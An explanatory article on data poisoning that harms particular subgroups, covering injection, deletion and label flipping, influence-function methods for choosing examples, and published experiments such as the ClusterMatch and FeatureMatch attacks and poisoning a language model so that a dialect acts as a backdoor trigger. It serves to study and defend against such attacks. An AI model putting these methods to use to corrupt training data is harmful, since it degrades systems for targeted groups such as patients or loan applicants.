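# Data poisoning by adding or removing training examples to harm particular subgroups

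## Training data, subgroups and two ways to tamper

Data poisoning means deliberately altering a machine-learning model's training data to change how the model behaves. An attacker can target everyone the model is used on, a single case, or a subgroup, such as the speakers of a dialect or loan applicants over sixty. An attack on a subgroup can increase the model's errors for that subgroup while the model still works well for most people. The attacker can do this by adding examples to the training set, removing them, or keeping them from being included.

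### How a classifier is fitted

A classifier is a function from the known facts about a case to a guess at an unknown one. A lender's classifier takes an applicant's income, debts and payment history and returns "will repay" or "will default". Supervised learning builds such a function from training examples, each of them a past case together with a label, the outcome that followed. A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on each guess. In the simplest version a wrong guess costs 1 and a right one costs 0; most training uses a smoother version in which a confident mistake costs more than a hesitant one. Training is a search for the parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, that give the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

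$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

The fitted function divides the possible inputs into one or more regions per label, and the border between regions with different labels is the decision boundary. If the only inputs are income and debt and the model is simple, the boundary is a straight line on a chart of the two. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan explain that the boundary with the fewest mistakes lies where the probability of a positive outcome, given the inputs, crosses one half, and poisoning moves the boundary away from there.

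Because training minimises an average, a small subgroup has little effect on where the model's decision boundary ends up. If the subgroup makes up a share $s$ of the examples, the average loss is $s$ times the subgroup's own average plus $(1-s)$ times everyone else's. At $s = 0.01$, cutting the subgroup's loss by 0.30 lowers the total by 0.003, and so does cutting everyone else's loss by about 0.003. Where one boundary cannot suit both, the one that minimises the loss will usually be close to the one that suits the majority. This can happen without an attacker. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that a model may accept qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in another simply because it had little training data from the second. A flexible enough model can still fit everyone by bending its boundary around the subgroup,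 but an attacker can exploit that same flexibility to make the model perform badly on the subgroup without affecting its performance on everyone else.

### Subgroups, injection and deletion

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) defines a subgroup, or "subpopulation", as a set of inputs that lie close together under some distance function. This covers demographic groups, whose members share an attribute such as sex, age or race, if the distance is set to 0 between two members and 1 between a member and an outsider. It also covers unnamed subgroups, such as a cluster of similar-looking photographs. For these, the attacker can measure distance between representations, the lists of numbers a network computes from its inputs before the final decision. The attacker specifies the target subgroup with a filter function $\mathcal{F}$ that returns 1 for members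 and 0 for all other inputs.

Injection means adding examples to the training set in order to change the trained model. Deletion means removing examples, or keeping them out, with the effect of changing the model. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) defines both formally. An attacker with a budget of $b$ who can only add examples produces a training set that contains all the original examples and at most $b$ more. An attacker who can only remove examples produces a subset of the original set that is at most $b$ examples smaller.

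Label flipping means giving an example a wrong label. An attacker can inject a mislabelled copy or, more powerfully, change the label of an example already in the set. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) treats modifying $k$ examples as equivalent to deleting $k$ and inserting $k$ new ones, so a flip in place is both a deletion and an injection. Suppose a subgroup has 100 training examples, all correctly labelled. Flipping 50 in place leaves 50 correct labels and 50 wrong ones. Injecting 50 mislabelled copies leaves 100 correct labels and 50 wrong ones, so the attacker needs 100 copies to make the numbers equal. Jagielski and colleagues measure the poisoning rate relative to the size of the subgroup, so those 100 copies are a rate of 1, or 100%, even if they make up a tiny fraction of the whole training set.

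Security writers have not always counted deletion as poisoning. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) lists removing points alongside inserting and editing them. The 2025 attack taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, describes data poisoning as inserting or modifying training samples and does not mention removal. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) include removal as a less frequent attack in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* Their example is a contributor to a shared legal data set who withholds every document on one statute. They expect the resulting model to lack information about that statute, whereas injected examples typically cause a model to learn something false.

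### Between everyone and one person

The oldest poisoning attacks, which security researchers call availability attacks, aimed to lower overall accuracy. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tested a simple version on 8,000 training images of handwritten digits. They gave random wrong labels to 20% of the images, and the accuracy of logistic regression, a linear classifier, fell from 90.1% to 83.0%. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point. Such an attack either does little harm or is easy to notice, and NIST notes that routine monitoring of accuracy and similar measures usually catches it.

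At the other extreme, the attacker wants the model to misjudge one particular input. A loan applicant, for example, might poison a lender's data to get their own loan approved. This can require very few changes. In an example from *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025), changing two labels among thousands turned the prediction for one image of a 0 into a 4. But the attacker has to know the input beforehand, and the attack does not reliably affect similar inputs.

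A backdoor attack teaches the model to respond to a trigger. Khan and Abusaqer stamped a small white square on 5% of their digit images and labelled those images 0. Logistic regression then classified 98.6% of stamped test images of other digits as 0, while its accuracy on unstamped images stayed at about 90%. To use this kind of backdoor, an attacker must also add the square to the input at test time.

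A subgroup attack falls between an attack on everyone and an attack on one input. Jagielski and colleagues describe a continuum set by the filter function. If the filter picks out a single point, the attack is on one input, and if it picks out the whole population, it is an availability attack. The cases in between are worth studying separately because they both harm members of the subgroup whom the attacker has never heard of and need no trigger, since the harm occurs on members' ordinary, unaltered inputs.

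Surveys classify subgroup attacks differently. NIST and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) put subpopulation attacks under targeted poisoning, whereas *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) gives an attack on fairness across a population as an example of an untargeted attack. Subgroup attacks can also be hard to distinguish from backdoors. Abbas and colleagues paired prompts in African American Vernacular English with toxic replies, so that the dialect itself became the trigger. No attacker has to be present, because speakers supply the trigger whenever they write in the dialect.

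### Measuring the damage

Jagielski and colleagues score an attack with two quantities. Write $f$ for the model that a learning algorithm produces from the clean training set $D$, and $f_p$ for the model that the same algorithm produces once the attacker has added the injected examples $D_p$. Target damage is the rise in error inside the subgroup:

$$\text{Target} = \Pr(f_p(x) \neq y \mid \mathcal{F}(x) = 1) - \Pr(f(x) \neq y \mid \mathcal{F}(x) = 1)$$

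Collateral damage is the rise in error among everyone else:

$$\text{Collateral} = \Pr(f_p(x) \neq y \mid \mathcal{F}(x) = 0) - \Pr(f(x) \neq y \mid \mathcal{F}(x) = 0)$$

Each $\Pr$ is a population error rate, which experimenters estimate on held-out test examples. The same formulas apply to deletion if $f_p$ is the model trained on $D \setminus R$, the training set without the removed examples $R$. A successful subgroup attack causes high target damage and low collateral damage while changing few examples. Both formulas compare the poisoned model with a clean one, $f$, which an experimenter can train but the owner of a poisoned system often doesn't have.

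The owner usually knows the model's overall accuracy, but harm to a small subgroup barely changes it. The rise in overall error is $s \times \text{Target} + (1-s) \times \text{Collateral}$, where $s$ is now the subgroup's share of the test set. In a test set of 10,000 cases with 100 from the subgroup, $s$ is 1%. If the model's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% on the subgroup and stays the same elsewhere, it makes 30 more mistakes and overall accuracy drops by 0.3 percentage points. For a model that is right about 90% of the time, 0.3 points is also the standard error of accuracy measured on 10,000 cases, so an owner could easily attribute the drop to chance.

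This concealment depends on the subgroup being small. If it made up half the test set, the same fall would take 15 points off overall accuracy. An attacker who wants to harm a large demographic group unnoticed therefore has to change which mistakes the model makes more than how many. Measures of fairness register changes of that kind. Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive decisions in both groups. With $\hat{Y}$ for the decision and $G$ for the group:

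$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=b)$$

Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires equal rates among people with the same true outcome $Y$:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=a, Y=y) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=b, Y=y), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

The condition for $y=1$ equalises true positive rates, and the condition for $y=0$ equalises false positive rates. A fairness gap is the amount by which an equality fails. Here are invented counts for a lender:

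| Group | Would repay | Approved among them | Would default | Approved among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (1,000 applicants) | 600 | 540 | 400 | 80 |
| b (200 applicants) | 120 | 96 | 80 | 4 |

The lender approves 620 of 1,000 applicants in group a (62%) and 100 of 200 in group b (50%), a demographic parity gap of 12 points. Among applicants who would repay, the approval rates are 90% and 80%, a gap of 10 points. Among those who would default, they are 20% and 5%, a gap of 15 points. The larger of these last two gaps can serve as a single equalized-odds gap. The model is right about 86% of the applicants in each group, so even comparing accuracy by group would not reveal these differences.

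Neither measure is a neutral standard of fairness. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender can satisfy demographic parity by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other at the same rate. They also object that when repayment rates differ between groups, parity rules out even a perfect predictor. Equalized odds always permits a perfect predictor. *Classification* acknowledges, however, that when the groups' repayment rates differ, the most accurate achievable model will generally have unequal error rates unless it is perfect.

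A performance gap between groups is not evidence of tampering. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, cites commercial gender classifiers whose accuracy differed greatly between groups, without suggesting that anyone had poisoned them. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) accordingly defines an attack on fairness by comparison with a model trained only on clean samples.

### What an attacker knows and controls

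Security researchers classify attackers by how much they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's design. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) assumes an attacker who knows even the model's starting parameters, because a guarantee against the best-informed attacker also holds against weaker ones. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what queries to the finished model reveal. Jagielski and colleagues study an attacker between these extremes, who never sees the training set or the victim's parameters but has other data from the same distribution, enough computing power to train a comparable model and, in most experiments, knowledge of the model's architecture. Similar data are enough for injection, because the attacker writes the new examples. Deletion requires more, because the attacker must have access to particular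 examples that already exist or are about to arrive.

Attackers also differ in how much of the training data they control. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) points out that an attacker who has not broken into the database can normally only add examples. Some attackers cannot choose the labels either. For example, anyone can submit a file to a malware-screening service, but the service's antivirus tools decide whether to label it malicious. Such an attacker cannot flip labels and has to design inputs that do harm under whatever labels the tools assign.

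Many people have some of this control without breaking into anything. Outsiders can post material on the web for automated collectors to find. OpenAI trained its 2019 language model GPT-2 on web pages whose links at least three Reddit users had interacted with, and Jagielski and colleagues note that a few accounts would have been enough to slip data in. Suppliers gather and curate data for others, and *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies at home and abroad, advises buyers to check third-party data on arrival and then guard it against their own insiders. Insiders have the most control. An annotator can flip the labels of existing examples, and an engineer with database access can delete records. Data subjects, the people the data describe, have some control too. Goldblum and colleagues describe tools that people use to alter their own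 photographs before posting them, to defeat facial recognition. Some people can also make a deletion request, a demand that the holder remove their records from a data set and from the models trained on it.

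## How one added or removed example changes a model

### A model that predicts the majority label

The simplest model an attacker could poison uses only each case's subgroup and predicts that subgroup's most common training label. Suppose a subgroup has 100 training examples, 80 positive and 20 negative, so the model predicts "positive" for every member. An attacker can reverse this prediction by injecting 61 negatives, which makes 81 negatives against 80 positives, or by deleting 61 positives, which leaves 19 positives against 20 negatives. Flipping labels takes only 31 changes, leaving 49 positives and 51 negatives, because each flip removes a positive and adds a negative, which narrows the lead of 60 by two instead of one. The first 59 injections change no predictions, the 60th produces a tie, and the 61st reverses the prediction for every member of the subgroup.

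Jagielski and colleagues prove a general version for any learner that picks each subgroup's label by majority, using only that subgroup's examples. Their attacker copies every example in the smallest subgroup and injects the copies with flipped labels. The two labels are then equally common in that subgroup, and the learner cannot distinguish the genuine examples from the injected ones. The number of injected examples needed depends on the size of the smallest subgroup. With 1,000 training examples and a smallest subgroup that makes up 1% of the population, 20 injected examples are enough with a probability of 99.3%.

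If all 100 examples are positive, the attacker can still create a negative majority by injecting 101 negatives or flipping 51 labels, but not by deleting examples, because there are no negatives to leave behind. After 99 deletions, the one remaining example is positive, and so is the prediction. After 100, the subgroup is empty, and the prediction depends on nearby training data. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, gives each case the most common label among the closest training examples, which would now come from other subgroups. The subgroup's members would get negative predictions only if most of those examples are negative.

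The main difference between the two strategies is that an attacker who adds examples can introduce inputs and labels that nobody in the subgroup supplied, in any quantity the collection process accepts. Removing examples can only change the balance among those that already exist, so their number limits the attack.

### The influence of one example

In logistic regression or a neural network, all subgroups share the same parameters. An example from one subgroup can therefore change predictions for another, and counting labels no longer shows what effect an example has. Retraining the model with and without the example does show this, but it is too slow to repeat for every example in a large data set. An influence function estimates the effect without retraining. Influence functions come from robust statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017.

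Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $\ell(z,\theta)$ for the loss on a labelled example $z$, and $L(\theta)$ for the average loss over the $n$ training examples, which is lowest at the fitted parameters $\hat\theta$. At that point the gradient $\nabla L(\hat\theta)$, the list of slopes of $L$ with respect to each parameter, is zero. Now add an example $z$ with a small weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $L(\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)$. The lowest point moves by some small amount $\Delta$, and the gradient has to be zero there too:

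$$\nabla L(\hat\theta + \Delta) + \epsilon\,\nabla \ell(z,\hat\theta+\Delta) = 0$$

Because $\nabla L$ is zero at $\hat\theta$, its value a short distance away is about $H\Delta$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of $L$, which records how quickly each slope changes as each parameter moves. In the other term, replacing $\hat\theta+\Delta$ with $\hat\theta$ makes only a tiny difference, since $\epsilon$ is already small. This leaves $H\Delta \approx -\epsilon\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$. Multiplying both sides by the inverse matrix $H^{-1}$ isolates $\Delta$. Each original example has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so adding one full example means setting $\epsilon = 1/n$:

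$$\Delta_{\text{add}} \approx -\frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

Removing an example that is already in the training set means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, which moves the parameters by the opposite amount.

The vector $-\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$ points in the direction in which the loss on $z$ falls fastest, so adding $z$ moves the model towards fitting $z$. The factor $H^{-1}$ makes the movement longer in directions where the average loss is nearly flat and shorter where it curves steeply, because moving in a flat direction barely raises the average loss on the other examples.

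To find the effect on a subgroup $S$, write $L_S$ for the subgroup's average loss. Multiply each parameter's shift by the slope of $L_S$ with respect to that parameter, and add up the products, which is what the symbol $\top$ stands for here:

$$\Delta L_S \approx -\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L_S(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

If this number is negative, adding $z$ helps the subgroup and removing $z$ harms it. An attacker therefore wants to inject examples for which the number is large and positive, and delete examples for which it is large and negative. Jagielski and colleagues also use influence functions to adjust the pixels of injected images.

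The formula also helps explain why subgroup attacks reduce overall accuracy so little. The gradient of the total training loss is zero at $\hat\theta$, so a small parameter shift that raises the total loss on the subgroup's training examples must, to a first approximation, lower the total loss on the remaining examples by the same amount.

An analyst can replace $L_S$ with any other smooth measure of the model. In *DIVINE*, Bhatt, Chien and colleagues (2021) used a fairness gap, which adds the difference in true positive rates between two groups to the difference in true negative rates and ranges from 0 to 2. In a toy example, they fitted logistic regression to five points, with perfect accuracy and a gap of 0. They injected one point whose label and group did not match its position. The refitted model classified five of the six points correctly, but the gap rose to 1. The injected point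 ranked first by influence on the gap, while a correctly classified outlier ranked first by influence on the loss.

We can check the formula on the subgroup with 80 positives and 20 negatives. The model has one parameter $\theta$, its estimate of the subgroup's share of positives, and is fit with the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. The best fit is $\hat\theta = 0.8$, the gradient for an example is $\hat\theta - y$, and $H$ is 1. Adding a negative should change $\theta$ by $-0.8/100 = -0.008$, and the exact change, from 80/100 to 80/101, is $-0.0079$. Removing a positive should change it by $(0.8-1)/100 = -0.002$, and the exact change, from 80/100 to 79/99, is $-0.0020$. Adding the first negative therefore shifts $\theta$ about four times as much as removing the first positive. If all 100 examples are positive, $\hat\theta$ is 1 and the gradient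 for each positive is zero, so removing one has no effect, while adding a negative changes $\theta$ by about $-0.01$.

### From one example to many

The usual way to estimate the effect of a whole group of examples is to add up their individual influences. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that this additivity comes from the approximation and is not a property of real retraining. The same small model shows how far apart the two can be:

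| Change | Positives | Negatives | Actual share of positives | Share estimated by adding influences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Inject 61 negatives | 80 | 81 | 49.7% | 31.2% |
| Delete 61 positives | 19 | 20 | 48.7% | 67.8% |
| Flip 31 positives | 49 | 51 | 49.0% | 49.0% |

Adding up the effects of single changes overstates the damage from injecting many examples, because each injection enlarges the subgroup and so reduces the effect of the next. But it understates the damage from deleting many examples, since the subgroup shrinks and each further deletion has a larger effect. Label flips leave the subgroup's size unchanged, and in this model the sum is exact for them.

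Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, measured similar errors with logistic regression on images of clothing. The more they changed an example's weight, the less the estimated ranking of examples agreed with the ranking from refitting the model. They also found that ranking examples by the effect of removing them gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of increasing their weight, even when they computed both effects exactly. Rankings by effect on the loss also differed from rankings by effect on the margin between the correct label and the highest-scoring wrong label. The choice of measure matters for poisoning because influence functions usually estimate changes in loss, while target damage counts errors.

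An attacker with a limited budget wants the most harmful subset of a given size, but testing every subset is impractical. A data set of 400 examples has over a billion subsets of four, and at one second per refit, testing them all would take more than 33 years. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) proposed a shortcut for statistical studies, intended for honest research in which a few missing or unrepresentative people might have decided the result. The method gives each observation a weight of 1, estimates its influence by calculating how the conclusion responds to a small change in that weight, and removes the observations with the most influence. It then reruns the analysis once without them. If the conclusion changes, the rerun confirms that removing a small subset can overturn it, which the influence calculation alone can only estimate.

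A trial of microcredit in Mexico covered about 16,500 households. The original analysis estimated the effect of access to loans on business profit at −4.5, with a standard error of 5.9. Removing one particular household changed the estimate to +0.4. Removing 15 households, less than 0.1% of the sample, changed it to +7.0 with a standard error of 2.5, a statistically significant result in the opposite direction. The original estimate was too noisy to be significant, but removing a few data points can also reverse significant results. In a study of a lottery for Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme, in Oregon, dropping 219 of about 23,000 respondents turned a highly significant benefit on one health measure into a significant harm.

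Collecting more data does not remove this sensitivity. A standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, but the effect of dropping the worst 1% approaches a constant. If the influences follow a normal distribution, Broderick and colleagues' figures imply that dropping the worst 1% moves an estimate by about 2.7 standard errors in a sample of 10,000, and by about 27 in a sample of a million. This sensitivity can arise even without outliers. It depends on how large the estimated effect is compared with the scatter in the data, and some of the conclusions they tested held after removing 5% or even 10% of the sample.

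The shortcut of adding up individual influences works best when the dropped share is small. In a simulated regression, Broderick and colleagues found it very accurate below about 2.5%. They warn that if it finds no subset whose removal would reverse a result, one can conclude only that no small subset would. In the subgroup with 80 positives and 20 negatives, for example, the shortcut predicts that deleting all 80 positives would lower the share of positives only to 64%, but deleting 61 is enough to bring it below half.

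### Where the search for a worst subset fails

Even for small subsets, the ranking can pick the wrong examples. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) tested several search methods on ordinary linear regression, which fits a straight line. In one test, they drew 1,000 points along a falling line and added a single point a million units away along both axes. That point alone made the fitted line rise, but its estimated influence was tiny. It had pulled the line so close to itself that almost no error remained, and the gradient depends on that error. The influence ranking therefore chose an ordinary point to delete, so the slope stayed positive.

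Another of their tests involves a subgroup. They took 1,000 points along a falling line and added ten more, far to the right and higher up, which followed a falling line of their own. A single line fitted to all the points has a slope of 0.52, but without the ten its slope is −0.99. The ten points ranked most influential were a mixture from both clusters, and dropping them did not reverse the slope. Adding up the exact effects of single deletions also failed. When one of the ten added points is removed, the other nine still pull the line upward, so each looks less important than it is. Statisticians call this masking. The majority-label model is an extreme case, because deleting any one of 80 positives changes no prediction, so adding up the individual effects of 61 deletions gives an estimate of zero.

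Masking can also occur among examples that are not outliers. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) similarly argues that picking the examples with the highest individual scores ignores interactions between examples and can count near-duplicates several times. Other scoring methods, such as Shapley values, average an example's effect over many possible training sets.

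A greedy search handles masking better. It deletes the single most influential example, refits the model, recalculates every influence and repeats. In Huang and colleagues' subgroup test, it found exactly the ten points. The version that calculated the exact effect of each single deletion was the only method to pass all their tests, on both artificial and real data, though they could also construct artificial data sets on which it fails. Repeated refitting takes little compute for linear regression, but for a large neural network each step could mean another full training run.

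### Deep networks

The derivation above assumes that the loss is smooth and has a single lowest point, and that training has reached it. Logistic regression with a suitable penalty on large parameters can realistically meet these conditions. A neural network's loss has many low points and flat stretches, and engineers usually stop training before it converges, so the Hessian may have no usable inverse. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that the standard repairs make the inverse computable but shift the estimate away from the effect of removing an example. Computing the inverse for billions of parameters is also impossible in practice, so researchers approximate it, which adds error. In poisoning experiments by Jagielski and colleagues, a simplified influence method made injected images more harmful to a small model but not to a large one, which may reflect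 these errors.

Another difficulty is that the same data can produce different models, because a network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples are random. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) therefore examines how an example changes the distribution of outcomes over many training runs. It identifies examples that drastically changed this distribution without necessarily changing its average. It also shows that influence functions are a limiting case of this approach, even without assuming that the loss has a single lowest point, which helps explain why their estimates are sometimes useful for networks.

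*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids both problems by following one training run. It fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, and treats training as a chain of small updates that each depend on the examples' weights. It then works backwards through the chain to calculate exactly how the final loss responds to a small change in each example's weight. This requires a training procedure in which small changes in weight have steady, proportionate effects, so ordinary procedures sometimes need adjusting first.

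The method was tested by deleting random 1% subsets of the training data and retraining. Its predicted losses had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance. This is a large advance, but a random 1% is an easier test than a subset chosen for maximum harm. The method still adds up individual effects, so masking remains possible. An outside attacker also would not know the random choices made in the victim's training run, and would have to average over several runs of their own.

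MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for every prediction, and each pass takes an amount of computation comparable to training. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, observe that one pass can also handle any weighted sum of predictions. A subgroup's average loss is such a sum, so one pass can score every training example for its effect on the subgroup. They also offer two methods for estimating separate results for many people with fewer passes than one per person. In tests on an image classifier and a 92-million-parameter language model, each method beat the alternatives at the task they designed it for.

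Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the training examples that influence functions score highest are the ones the model learned from. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that showed a given grammar pattern or fact, and kept the test questions that only the fully trained model got right. For these questions, they checked whether influence functions ranked the withheld sentences highest. For one pattern, sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked examples were withheld sentences. The figure was at most 35% for facts and at most 30% for words such as "himself", where a simple keyword search scored 100%. Many of the other top-ranked grammar examples were still relevant, because a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". An attacker who deleted only the obvious examples of a pattern would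 leave this indirect evidence in place. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that better attribution could make harmful removal requests easier to target.

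## Injecting mislabelled examples from a chosen subgroup

Influence scores help an attacker who can inspect the training set, but most people who could add data to it cannot see it. Jagielski and colleagues designed their subgroup attack for an attacker without this access, who works from an auxiliary data set, a separate sample of the same population. The attacker picks a subgroup, takes some of its members from the auxiliary set, mislabels them and places them where the model's developers will collect them along with much more legitimate data. The idea first appeared in a 2019 workshop paper, and the main experiments followed in 2020, with a revision in 2021.

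### Choosing the subgroup

Jagielski and colleagues define the target subgroup in two ways. One of these, FeatureMatch, selects everyone with a chosen combination of attributes, such as Black women whose education ended with high school. It requires annotations for those attributes, which census records already contain but photographs usually lack.

ClusterMatch works without annotations. The attacker trains a network on the auxiliary set and records its representation of each example. Principal component analysis, a standard compression method, reduces each representation to ten numbers. The k-means algorithm then places 100 centres and forms clusters by assigning each example to the nearest centre. The attacker picks one cluster, and the filter function returns 1 for any input that lies closer to that cluster's centre than to any other.

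Attacks do more damage when the attacker clusters the examples using better representations. Jagielski and colleagues clustered images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as birds and trucks. When they used raw pixels, the attack raised the error in the five worst-hit clusters by an average of 18.7 percentage points. The average increase was 32.7 points when they used the representations from the network's last layer. Varying the number of clusters between 50 and 400 made little difference.

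After choosing a target subgroup, the attacker draws members of it from the auxiliary set, gives them all the same wrong label, and injects them into the training data. Jagielski and colleagues use the label with the highest loss, which is the one to which the model assigns the lowest probability. At a poisoning rate of 2, the injected labels outnumber the subgroup's original ones by two to one.

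### Why a well-separated cluster limits collateral damage

Suppose a lender's model approves every applicant whose credit score is above 50, and the attacker wants it to reject a subgroup with scores from 51 to 54. Raising the cut-off to 55 does this without harming anyone else, provided no other applicants score between 50 and 55. If the subgroup's scores instead run from 80 to 84, a model with a single cut-off can reject them only by also rejecting everyone between 50 and 80. That would add so much to the average loss that training will normally leave the cut-off at 50, and the attack fails.

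A more flexible model can reject scores from 80 to 84 and approve those on either side. The injected labels cause the target damage, but the collateral damage depends on who else has such scores. An attacker can therefore keep it low through the choice of subgroup. If only the subgroup has scores in that range, the collateral damage is zero. If many other applicants do too, either the model rejects them as well, or their correct labels outweigh the injected ones and protect the subgroup. In the 2019 version, Jagielski and colleagues illustrate the same point in two dimensions, where a straight boundary can cut off a cluster at the edge of its class, but cutting off one in the middle also removes a large part of the class.

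Members of a cluster also tend to be misclassified together. Jagielski and colleagues tested this with Witches' Brew, an existing attack that tries to make a model misclassify specific images. The attack succeeded on average on 7.2% of 30 target images drawn at random from one class, compared with 13.4% when all 30 came from a single cluster.

### The experiments

Jagielski and colleagues split each data set into three parts with no overlap: a training set for the victim, an auxiliary set for the attacker and a test set for measuring the damage. They split CIFAR-10 into 25,000 training, 25,000 auxiliary and 10,000 test images. They trained networks to predict gender from the face photographs in UTKFace, using 7,000 training, 7,000 auxiliary and 6,054 test images. The IMDB task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with 12,500 reviews for training and 12,500 for the attacker.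 The UCI Adult task was to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

For every data set except UCI Adult, they attacked both a small and a large model. For the small face model, they trained only the final layer of a pre-trained network, about 8,000 parameters, while for the large one they trained all 134 million. The table gives the target damage, in percentage points, from ClusterMatch attacks at a poisoning rate of 2.

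| Data and model | Clean accuracy | Worst subgroup | Mean of worst 5 | Mean of worst 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | 80.3% | 53.5 | 48.0 | 41.8 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 86.3% | 74.2 | 62.7 | 51.1 |
| UTKFace, small | 84.6% | 55.6 | 33.5 | 29.4 |
| UTKFace, large | 96.3% | 45.5 | 43.2 | 40.5 |
| IMDB, small | 88.9% | 20.3 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| IMDB, large | 91.3% | 50.6 | 30.3 | 20.6 |
| UCI Adult | 83.7% | 66.7 | 36.7 | 22.4 |

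It is unclear how many injected examples produced the two highest figures. The attack reached 74% on CIFAR-10 at rates of both 1 and 2. Jagielski and colleagues mention 126 injected images in their introduction, but their results table gives a subgroup size of 144. Both numbers may be right, because the table averages subgroup sizes over three poisoning rates, and the worst-affected cluster can differ between rates. At a rate of 1, either number is less than 0.6% of the training set. For the 66.7% on UCI Adult, they report 48 injected examples, but 48 is also the average subgroup size in their table, and poisoning a subgroup of that size at a rate of 2 would take 96.

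Real networks responded more gradually than the majority-label model. At a poisoning rate of 0.5, when correct labels still outnumbered wrong ones by two to one, the large network's error rose by an average of 29.4 points in the five worst-hit CIFAR-10 clusters. It rose by 61.6 points at a rate of 1 and by hardly more at a rate of 2. No subgroup's accuracy fell to zero. On UCI Adult, more poison sometimes did less damage, which Jagielski and colleagues attribute to the irregular loss surface of neural networks.

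Collateral damage was mostly about 1.5 points or less. For the five worst-hit subgroups at a rate of 1, it averaged 1.4 points on UCI Adult, 1.3 to 1.4 on CIFAR-10 and at most about half a point on IMDB. The highest figure was 2.9 points, for the large face model.

These rates are low, but they apply to nearly everyone. The five worst-hit clusters for the large CIFAR-10 network had about 180 training images each, or 0.7% of the total, so a cluster of that size would have about 72 test images. A rise of 61.6 points among those is about 45 extra errors, while a rise of 1.3 points among the other 9,900 or so is about 130. Most of the extra errors therefore fell outside the target, and overall accuracy dropped by about 1.7 points, enough for a careful owner to notice. Some of this may be ordinary variation between training runs. For the small IMDB model, error outside the target fell by 0.29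 points.

### Attacks on demographic groups

FeatureMatch usually did less damage than ClusterMatch, but its targets are easier to recognise as social groups. On UCI Adult at a poisoning rate of 2, accuracy for Black women who were high-school graduates fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. On UTKFace, accuracy fell by 15.2 points for white people aged 30 to 45 and from 100% to 60% for Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60, the worst-hit group. That 40-point fall was the same at all three poisoning rates, which suggests that the test set contained only a handful of people from that group (two errors among five people, for example, would produce the same fall).

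The face model received only pixels as input, yet its vulnerability to FeatureMatch indicates that it had learned to distinguish groups by age and race while learning to predict gender. ClusterMatch can also pick out demographic groups without annotations. One UTKFace cluster consisted mainly of older white men, and another mainly of bearded or darker-skinned men.

Target damage includes errors in either direction, even those that favour the subgroup. In the 2019 experiments on UCI Adult, five of the six groups that FeatureMatch harmed most were white men with little education, and the poisoned model overestimated their incomes. The sixth was highly educated white women, whose incomes it underestimated. Both kinds of error count as successful attacks, but a lender using such a model would treat the men and women very differently.

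Later experiments relabelled existing examples instead of injecting copies. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) attacked a network that looks for signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They relabelled between 5% and 100% of the positive images from one sex or age group as "no finding". The network then missed more pneumonia in that group, and for most groups the same happened on X-rays from two outside collections. The attack also affected patients of neighbouring ages. Targeting those aged 60 to 80 raised the miss rate for those aged 40 to 60, as one would expect if the network cannot clearly separate the two groups.

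Kulkarni and colleagues also report that attacks on one sex left the other unharmed, but their measure cannot establish this. It tracks how far a group's results diverge from the overall results as more labels change. When they targeted women, it was 3.91 for women and −3.91 for men. With only two groups, one must be better than the average whenever the other is worse.

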